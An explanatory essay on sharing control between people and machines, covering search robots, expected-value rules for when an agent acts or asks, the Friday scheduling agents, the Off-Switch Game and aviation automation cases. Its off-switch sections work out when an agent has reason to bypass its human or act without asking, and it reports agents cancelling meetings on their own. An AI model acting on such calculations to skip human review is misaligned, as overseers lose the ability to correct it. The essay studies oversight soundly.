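When the machine chose, the participant could only classify objects. The searchers swept wide areas on their own, and some switched to a close search whenever she confirmed a find. When the participant chose, she assigned the searchers and ordered every change of role. With mixed initiative, she could direct any searcher, but any she didn't direct found their own tasks.

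In Hardin and Goodrich's first experiment, with 12 people, the arrangements did not differ significantly on the main measures of success. For the second, with 18 people, the researchers slowed the searchers and halved their chance of spotting anything, which made good human direction more valuable.

| Second experiment | Machine chose | Person chose | Either could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
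| Terrain covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time searchers spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Average time to classify an object (simulator steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The probability of success combined the chance that a missing person was in the searched area with the chance that a searcher would notice them. On their own, the searchers covered the most ground but concentrated on the wrong places, and 88% of the objects classified in that condition were irrelevant. When the person directing them chose, searchers stood idle because she was busy or hadn't noticed they had finished.

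Mixed initiative removed the idleness and kept her judgement about where to look. But it did only modestly better than human-chosen control, and the two tied on the number of missing people found. The comparison with machine-chosen control is also a little unfair, because in that condition she could not direct the search or decide when roles changed.

Conflict did not do much harm here. Participants often overrode the searchers, sometimes sending distant ones when closer ones were free, but the rest of the team carried on. Hardin and Goodrich concluded that mixed initiative needs people and machines with complementary abilities, machines that can make progress without waiting for input, and an interface that makes it easy to direct many machines.

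### One operator and one robot

Conflict matters more when there is only one robot to control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a program that could switch a robot between joystick control and autonomous navigation. The operator could switch it too. The program used a performance trigger. A route planner calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing unexpected was in the way, and the program compared this with the robot's actual speed:

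e(t) = ideal speed − actual speed

E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t − 1)

E is a running average of the shortfall e, so a brief hesitation hardly changes it. In the first version, the program switched control when E passed 0.07 metres per second. A stopped robot has the maximum shortfall, 0.1, so if E starts at zero, it passes the threshold at the twentieth reading.

Chiou and colleagues chose these numbers by replaying earlier trials and finding the values that best matched when operators had switched on their own. But in a pilot test the program switched far too often, so the team replaced the fixed threshold with graded categories of error. They also added a rule against switching while the robot was reversing, because its driver was probably getting it out of a tight spot.

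Sixteen people then drove a simulated robot through a course in which sensor noise sometimes hampered the robot and a puzzle sometimes distracted the operator. They took an average of 374 seconds with mixed initiative, 392 when only the program could switch, and 419 when only the operator could. But they had done the operator-only trials seven months earlier, so they had more practice in the other two conditions. The program also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for four people, so its switches seem unlikely to account for the 45-second difference between mixed initiative and operator-only switching.

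People reported the least workload when only the program could switch control and the most when only they could. This fits the complaint that managing who has control is itself work, though practice could also explain some of the difference.

The advantage disappeared when 12 people drove a real robot around a university building, looking for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. This time the researchers varied the order of the conditions. Runs averaged 328 seconds when only the operator could switch, 350 with mixed initiative and 366 with the joystick alone. Runs were reliably faster when only the operator could switch than with the joystick alone, but mixed initiative did not differ reliably from either.

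When some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the program registered the detour as a failure to approach the goal and switched to autonomous navigation. The operators then switched back. There were about 15 switches per run with mixed initiative, where either the operator or the program could switch, compared with nine when only the operator could. Runs in which the program intervened more often also took longer, although it may have intervened more because people were driving badly. A pause of a couple of seconds after each switch did not prevent the switching back and forth, because the detours lasted longer.

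Measuring speed more accurately would not have helped, because the program had the wrong goal. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting what the operator intends, explaining each switch, and letting either side refuse one. A simpler fix might be a button that prevents the program from taking over during the next 30 seconds. This would give the operator a temporary control guarantee, in the terms of Mercier and colleagues.

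*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) reports a further simulation with 20 people, split into one group per condition so that practice in one could not affect results in the other. Both groups got faster over five runs. By the last run, the group using operator-chosen switching averaged 280 seconds and the mixed-initiative group averaged 282. The researchers concluded that practice had partly caused the earlier advantage.

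Practice also affected how people felt about sharing control. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) gave questionnaires to 20 operators over five such runs. With mixed initiative, operators' trust in the robot and sense of mutual understanding both rose significantly. Operators in that group who reported better understanding switched control less often and finished sooner. The group had only ten people, and the result could mean either that understanding prevents needless switching or that people whose runs went well felt they understood the robot.

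### Delegating with a playbook

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described a "playbook" meant to keep the choice with the person while reducing the work of choosing. The idea comes from team sports, where every player knows what to do from one short call. The person and the machine share a set of named plans, or plays, each made up of smaller tasks.

Suppose an operator wants three drones to search a valley. She calls the "search area" play, marks the valley on a map, and adds that the drones must stay away from a village and return within an hour. The software divides the valley among the drones and plans their routes. If no plan fits her limits, it should report this so that she can relax one. She decides how much to delegate each time, and can specify a particular drone's route herself or leave the rest of the planning to the software.

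This is adaptable automation, because nothing changes until she calls a play. One call replaces many separate decisions, and she can prepare most of the details before the mission gets busy. But someone must have already written a suitable play, and software can satisfy every stated limit and still fail to do what she intended.

Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version in 2005 with a game of capture the flag, in which participants supervised up to eight simulated robots against an opposing team. Depending on the condition, participants could use plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both. Those who could do both generally won more often and finished sooner than those restricted to one. The result supports giving people a choice of how much to delegate, but because no condition let the machine choose, it does not show that people choose better than an adaptive system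 would.

### Where the evidence conflicts

Brian Kidwell and colleagues made that comparison in 2012, in a simulation where people supervised several unmanned vehicles. Participants had a higher workload when they set the level of automation themselves than when the system adjusted it to their performance, but they were better at noticing changes and more confident in their decisions. The extra work may have kept them involved, much as ten minutes of manual control did in 1996.

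Choosing when to switch control added workload fairly consistently across these experiments, but the results conflict on whether the machine should choose instead. Robot-chosen switching looked better than human-chosen switching in the first simulation by Chiou and colleagues, and worse in the wilderness search. Neither result isolates the effect of who decides, because practice favoured robot-chosen switching in the simulation, and robot-chosen switching in the search also prevented the supervisor's knowledge from being used.

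The case for mixed initiative depends largely on how much the person would otherwise neglect. A supervisor of 200 searchers cannot attend to them all, so machines that find their own work are useful. When an attentive operator has only one robot, the machine can add much less, and its mistakes interrupt her directly. Mixed initiative may be more valuable if she loses contact with the robot or becomes incapacitated, but Chiou and colleagues did not test those cases. The operators in their simulations also expected the distractions and sensor noise, so the results are weak evidence of how people share control when they are surprised.

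## How can an agent work out whether to act, ask or wait?

The program that shared a robot with the operators in Chiou's experiments switched control when the robot moved too slowly. An AI agent about to delete a folder has no such simple measurement. It has to weigh the chance that its user wants the deletion against the harm of deleting the folder if she doesn't, and against the trouble of asking her. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

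Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Each option then has an expected value of

p × (value if she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if she doesn't)

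Plotted against p, the expected value of each option is a straight line, and the best option at any value of p is the one with the highest line. Acting is best when p is high, and doing nothing is best when it is low. Asking usually gains a little less than acting if the user wants the action, but loses much less if she doesn't, so its line can be the highest in the middle. In that case, the agent does nothing below a lower threshold, acts above an upper one, and asks in between.

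### Why the reviewer's attention changes the answer

Suppose a wanted deletion is worth 1, an unwanted one costs 20, a question costs 0.1, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. The user approves every deletion she wants and refuses every one she doesn't. The expected values are:

Do nothing: 0

Act: p − 20(1 − p) = 21p − 20

Ask: p − 0.1

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1. It is better than acting when p − 0.1 > 21p − 20, which simplifies to p < 0.995. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.995.

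Now suppose the user still approves every wanted deletion but catches only a share c of the unwanted ones. Asking is then worth

p − 20(1 − c)(1 − p) − 0.1

If she catches 13.6%, a rate that researchers have measured in people approving an AI agent's actions, the value of asking becomes 18.28p − 17.38. This is above zero only when p > 17.38/18.28, or about 0.951, and above the value of acting, 21p − 20, only when p is below about 0.963. The range in which the agent should ask has almost disappeared, to between about 0.951 and 0.963.

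| Share of unwanted deletions the user catches | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 and 0.995 |
| 90% | 0.7 and 0.994 |
| 50% | 0.918 and 0.990 |
| 13.6% | 0.951 and 0.963 |
| 10.5% or less | Never |

The lower threshold moves most. At p = 0.9, asking a perfect reviewer is worth 0.8, but asking the reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes is worth −0.93, so the agent should leave the folder alone. If it asks her anyway, there is about a 9% chance that she will approve deleting something she wanted to keep. Above the upper threshold, the agent has reason to act without asking the careless reviewer, because the harm she would prevent, 20c(1 − p), is smaller than the loss from asking.

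The catch rate also depends on the agent's policy for when to ask. If it asks only when it is about 99% sure that a deletion is wanted, roughly one request in 100 is for an unwanted deletion, and Caruso and colleagues found that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. Reviewers may also tire as requests pile up. A catch rate measured under one policy could be wrong if the agent starts asking more or less often.

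The other values can change too. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. If she is in a hurry, failing to help her does more harm, which lowers the threshold. He also recommended that an agent do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

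A coding agent could similarly move the folder somewhere recoverable instead of deleting it. If the loss from an unwanted move is only 0.5, the agent should move the folder without asking even a perfect reviewer once p is above 0.8. With the 13.6% reviewer, it should never ask and should move the folder whenever p is above a third.

### Can language models apply the rule?

LookOut had one yes-or-no question to ask, but an AI agent can ask almost anything. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models choose among candidate questions by computing

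net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

In the value-of-information method, the model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates possible answers to each question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. If no question has a positive net value, it acts. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, which ignores what is at stake. In one comparison, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, and each question carried the same penalty in both tasks. In the medical task, the model asked questions for several more rounds with the value-of-information method than with the fixed threshold.

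Across guessing games, diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was very high. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the model still asked and ended with a slightly negative score. Dong and colleagues also applied the same penalty to every question, although users probably find repeated interruptions more annoying than the first.

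*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) added the possibility that the user corrects the agent afterwards. In planning household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than always asking. When corrections were easy, it often acted first and let the user object. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions the more effort they put into reasoning, so better reasoning doesn't seem to produce sensible questions by itself.

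These results support using the rule to resolve ambiguous requests, where a wrong guess is usually a nuisance. The rule is harder to apply to preventing rare disasters because the probabilities have to be accurate near 1. In the deletion example, an agent with a perfect reviewer should ask at p = 0.99 and act at p = 0.999. A developer would need thousands of cases to check that a model can tell these apart, since 1,000 deletions at p = 0.999 should include only about one mistake. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less accurate for medical diagnosis.

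*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a fourth option, "assist", in which the agent offers a draft or suggestion that the user can reject. It also counts the harms of interrupting, questioning, acting wrongly and invading privacy separately. This is useful because a background action may interrupt nobody and still do a great deal of damage.

### What if the person doesn't answer?

In the cases so far, the user has always replied, but in 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California had to deal with users who didn't. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. The first version learned from the user's past choices when to ask her and when to act alone. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even if her colleagues were already in the meeting room and didn't know whether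 she was coming.

The group then had Friday act alone if the user did not reply within five minutes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe four failures that followed:

- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
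- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

Waiting forever and acting after a fixed time were both too rigid. Scerri and colleagues replaced them with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handing over a decision, gaining time and taking the decision back. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A lets the agent decide, and D changes the arrangements, for example by delaying the meeting. H(5)A means asking the person, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the agent decide. HDA adds a change such as delaying the meeting before the agent takes over.

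If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the expected value of asking first is

EV = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by T. Qₕ and Qₐ are the expected quality of the person's and the agent's decisions, and W is the penalty for waiting. The integral covers cases where the person replies by T, and the last term covers cases where she doesn't.

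Suppose a meeting is about to start, and Friday asks its user whether she is coming. Her answer is worth 10 and Friday's guess is worth 4. She takes five minutes to reply on average, and her chance of replying in the next minute stays the same however long she has already taken. A wait of t minutes subtracts 0.1t² for the inconvenience to her colleagues. With these invented numbers, guessing immediately is worth 4, waiting until she replies is worth 5, and H(5)A, which means guessing if she hasn't replied after five minutes, is worth about 6.5.

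The best time to stop waiting is after six minutes. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute and each improves the decision by 6, so waiting gains an average of 1.2 a minute. After t minutes, the harm from waiting grows by 0.2t a minute, which reaches 1.2 at six minutes. If Friday could announce a 15-minute delay at the start, at a loss of 1, and nobody minded waiting during it, the value would rise to about 8.8, because she would almost certainly reply in that time.

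If the harm from waiting grew steadily instead of accelerating, an agent that was right to ask at first would be right to keep waiting. This is a good defence of the ordinary permission prompt, which has no deadline. An agent cleaning up old files can wait until Monday because each hour of delay does little harm. An agent defending a server from an intruder can't wait that long, so it needs a plan for when nobody replies.

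Scerri and colleagues estimated these quantities for real meetings. For a small meeting with the user in her office, acting alone was worth 14.8, asking and then acting was worth 41.9, and waiting indefinitely was worth −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting alone, because she was unlikely to reply in time. No single strategy was best for every meeting, so Friday planned ahead for each case, using a model with 2,800 possible states for a single meeting. Each extra delay of the same meeting carried a larger penalty, and the program effectively ruled out a fourth.

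From June to December 2000, ten users' agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and never repeated the four kinds of failure. This is decent evidence that the approach works in daily life, but the users belonged to one research group and the approach was compared only with a version that had plainly failed. Some users also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

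### Why would an agent let a person stop it?

An agent that chooses actions by expected value might calculate that it should prevent its user from interfering. If it is sure of its goal, being switched off can only hinder it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when such an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, a robot is considering an action with a value of U to the person. The robot wants whatever is best for her but is unsure what U is. It can bypass her and act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. A rational person who knows U allows the action if it is positive and stops the robot if it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0:

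E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The deletion example with a perfect reviewer is the same as this game, except that it adds a small penalty for asking. Without the penalty, waiting is worth p and acting is worth 21p − 20. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 more than acting at p = 0.99, but only 0.02 more at p = 0.999. The incentive to wait comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty, so it disappears when the agent is certain.

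The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's goal is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible. They also model an adult who usually chooses well but sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

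Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′ measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action increases with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the expected loss if her overrides were random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better by deciding alone.

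Whether asking is better than acting depends on which mistakes the user makes. In the deletion example, if asking takes no time or effort and her only error is to approve unwanted deletions, asking is never worse than acting, though it may be worse than doing nothing. If she also refuses 5% of the deletions she wants, asking beats acting only when 20c(1 − p) > 0.05p. This holds up to p = 0.9975 if she catches every unwanted deletion, but only up to about p = 0.982 if she catches 13.6% of them. In the second case, an agent that is 99% sure she wants the deletion would have a reason to delete without asking.

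This conclusion is uncomfortable because the agent may be wrong about how sure it should be. A designer cannot fix this by making the agent extremely unsure of everything, since it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people who reason imperfectly. The agent must be uncertain to leave its off switch enabled, but uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will. A permission prompt enforced outside the model is still necessary because it works even when the model's confidence is misplaced.

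The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when she doesn't. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

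| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without being able to describe the code, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. Even though the user is perfectly rational, the agent does better by running old code without consulting her and asking only about new code, which gives 1.75.

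Telling her which code it is would solve this. She could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, a rational person can safely make every decision. Partial information is less dependable, and they found cases where letting the agent send a limited message made it defer less. A permission prompt that shows a command but not what it will affect may leave the user in much the same position as the owner of the old computer.

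### Learning whose judgement to use

An agent needs some way to estimate how good its reviewer is. Older methods let a model hand a case to a person whenever it was unsure. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the model also learns from the person's past decisions and hands over a case when that person is likely to do better. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the prediction itself despite its doubts.

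*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a sounder way to train models to decide when to defer to a particular expert. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the model also chooses what information to give the expert, since the same advice may correct one person's mistake but add little for another.

A coding agent could use this approach to send database commands to one engineer and network changes to another. But the method needs a record of cases where someone later established the right answer, and a reviewer may see only a few dangerous commands a year. The basic method also assumes that either the model or the person must decide. When both are unreliable, it may be better to leave the folder alone.

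### What language-model agents still need

Friday chose among a few actions in a situation its designers had described in advance. An agent with access to someone's email and files may face situations nobody described. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that developers should adapt the earlier methods to such agents instead of relying on fluent conversation. Users tend to specify the result they want more clearly than the authority they are giving the agent. Someone who asks an assistant to organise a busy week may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting.

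They want agents to use explicit rules for moving between acting, asking for information, seeking authorisation and returning control. These rules would have to account for uncertainty about what a tool will do, whether anyone can reverse its effects, what the agent is allowed to do and whether the person is available. Friday's model already covered availability. Uncertainty about tools is a larger problem for a coding agent, because a command that looks harmless may start a harmful script.

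Mirsky and colleagues also want the software that coordinates agents to record who is responsible for what and which commitments are outstanding. If one agent fails to finish a backup, for example, the software should hold the deletion that depends on it rather than simply call the model again. They warn that escalating a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They present their proposals as a research agenda and have not tested them together in a working agent. The mathematical guarantees of the older methods may also fail if a model misreads an instruction.

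Finally, they think users should be able to limit an agent without specifying every action, and that the agent should respect those limits even if it could earn more autonomy. The researchers who used Friday could set simple limits of this kind, such as forbidding it to move a meeting to lunchtime or to act alone in certain situations. Friday then looked for the best strategy among those that remained. Such limits hold however confident the agent is, which is not guaranteed under an expected-value rule.

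## When should the machine be able to overrule the person?

Friday's users could forbid it to act alone, but some safety systems restrict the person instead, because in some emergencies nobody can respond in time. On a training flight, a student pilot blacked out during a turn at more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery* that the student's instructor kept radioing him to recover, with less than four seconds left before impact. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

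Software that can take the controls from an unconscious pilot might also take them from a pilot who knows what she is doing. In 2000, Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to compare the two risks in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It needs the rates at which the person and the machine miss real failures and respond to false alarms, the consequences of each mistake, and the probability of a failure. If correct responses lose nothing, each party's expected loss is

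L = p × M × (loss from a miss) + (1 − p) × F × (loss from a false alarm)

Here p is the probability that the failure is real, M is the probability that the party misses it, and F is the probability that the party responds to a false alarm. The party with the lower expected loss should have authority. A person who decides correctly but too late counts as having missed the failure.

### An engine alarm during take-off

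Inagaki applied this kind of reasoning to an engine failure during take-off. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should abort. Above it, there may be too little runway left to stop, so she should take off and make an emergency landing. She has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

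Suppose a computer aborts the take-off whenever the alert comes on below V1. It is never late (M = 0), but it also aborts for every false alarm (F = 1). The pilot recognises half of the false alarms (F = 0.5). Far below V1 she always brakes in time (M = 0), but just below it she brakes too late in 10% of real failures (M = 0.1) and runs off the end of the runway, which counts as a loss of 100. A needless abort counts as a loss of 1 at low speed and 5 just below V1, where stopping is harder.

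| Speed | Share of alerts that are real | Expected loss if the pilot decides | Expected loss if the computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Just below V1 | 90% | 9.25 | 0.50 |
| Just below V1 | 20% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Just below V1 | 5% | 2.88 | 4.75 |

These numbers are invented, but they show the same pattern as Inagaki's proof. At speeds far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances. A computer with a poor sensor should not have authority even just below V1.

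Inagaki also considered how a pilot could keep authority throughout. The display would have to show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", because an engine failure means abort before V1 and go after it. But in a 1999 experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between the pilot and the computer.

The best arrangement may also depend on what the designer wants to minimise. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The work finished soonest when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it in time (level 6 of the 1978 scale), but the operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted first and then informed her (level 7).

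### Überlingen: two orders that would each have worked

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The following times come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

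| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, as the Tupolev's pilot begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
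| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either advisory, because TCAS did not send them to the ground. He was working alone at two radar screens and had turned his attention to a third aircraft. All 71 people aboard the two planes died.

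The BFU concluded that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes its finding that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The rules did not make clear whether the controller or TCAS had priority. The Tupolev's operating manual put air traffic control first, international procedures let pilots use their best judgement, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing operator based its training on clearer US guidance.

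In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS advisory even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It argued that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, gave TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions in November 2003.

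TCAS cannot move the aircraft, so the pilot has to carry out its advice. The rule to follow that advice makes sense because the devices on the two aircraft coordinate their first advisories, and a pilot who does the opposite can undo the other crew's avoidance maneuver. TCAS can reverse an advisory in flight, but only under strict conditions, which the two aircraft never met. Those conditions keep it from reversing so often that pilots stop trusting it.

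### Can a pilot exceed the aircraft's limits?

Flight-envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. Airbus and Boeing disagree on whether a pilot should be able to exceed those limits. In the normal flight-control mode, the computers of an Airbus A320 or A330 prevent the aircraft from stalling, banking past 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near the limits, but a pilot can exceed them by using enough force.

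With a hard limit, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging where the stall begins. A soft limit lets her overstress the aircraft if the alternative is hitting the mountain. The hard limit gives the computers what Mercier and colleagues call a control guarantee, while the soft limit lets the pilot pre-empt the computers.

A hard limit also depends on good data. When Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings, it also lost its stall protection, and the pilot flying may not have realised that the protection was gone. A machine should give up authority when its data are unreliable, but a person who has come to depend on its protection needs to know when it is no longer there.

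Machines can sometimes help by completing what the pilot is trying to do. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a terrain warning by immediately applying full thrust to climb, but they left the speed brakes extended, which slowed their climb. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. Doing so would not have overruled the crew's intention, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and full thrust together.

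### The F-16 system that waits until the last moment

The system that saved the student is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It uses GPS and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It first warns the pilot. If she does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then gives control back.

The collision-avoidance system's designers gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The first rule means that the system should act only when it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, as Skoog explains in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The second lets pilots fly low or in close formation without interruption. It also gives them less reason to turn the system off. Pilots of small aircraft often ignore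 or disable ground-collision systems that raise too many unnecessary alarms, according to LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*.

Auto GCAS avoids interfering by acting late. The reasoning, according to Aviation Today (2018), is that a pilot who was conscious and knew where she was would already have reacted by then.

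The team that developed the system on a research F-16 at first let pilots override it at any time. In an account reproduced by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, Skoog recalls that a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, which made an accidental movement much less likely to spoil it. The pilot could still pull up harder, within limits, or stop the recovery by turning the system off with a paddle switch on the control stick.

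Shapiro reports that the final tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Both F-16 counts come from the system's developers, but they are more believable than most claims about prevented accidents because the system acts only when a crash is seconds away.

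Acting so late is harder in a small civilian aircraft. Its autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g, so it has to start a recovery earlier, when the pilot may still be planning to turn away. LeClair and colleagues describe a test system that had few unnecessary activations over 53 flights, apparently because it could choose among several escape paths. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in its software. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that researchers still pay too little attention to unnecessary activations.

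### MCAS: authority based on one sensor

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could move the horizontal stabilizer. It pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could act again five seconds after they let go. False readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

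A separate pair of switches cut off electrical power to the stabilizer. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the Lion Air crew did not use these switches, although another crew had on the same aircraft's previous flight. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but could not move the stabilizer by hand because the aircraft was going too fast, so they turned the power back on.

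The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessments had assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions", which amounts to setting the pilot's M close to zero in the formula above. The NTSB also said that the FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions without clearly directing manufacturers to consider how several simultaneous alarms would affect a crew. According to Aerospace America, the combination of alerts did not prompt the crews to perform the right procedure immediately, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to that combination.

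Boeing revised the software to use both of the aircraft's sensors. According to AIR101 (2019), the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress in September 2019 that the revised MCAS would not operate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The NTSB also wanted Boeing to reassess how pilots would respond, taking every possible alert into account. The software changes are the more dependable safeguard because they reduce how much a crew has to do correctly in the first few seconds.

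### What made machine authority work?

Auto GCAS has a narrow task, acts late, checks its data, gives a warning before it acts and has an off switch. MCAS also had a narrow task, so that alone is not enough. A narrow task lets engineers test most of what the machine might do, as they did for Auto GCAS with 1,670 recoveries, but they still have to test the right things.

Waiting until the last moment to intervene gives the person the most time to respond, but it works only if the machine can still prevent the harm. At Tempe, Uber's one-second braking delay left too little time for that. The machine also doesn't need to wait when an unnecessary intervention would do little damage. For example, the automatic safety systems that Britain's nuclear regulator expects can start well before the last moment.

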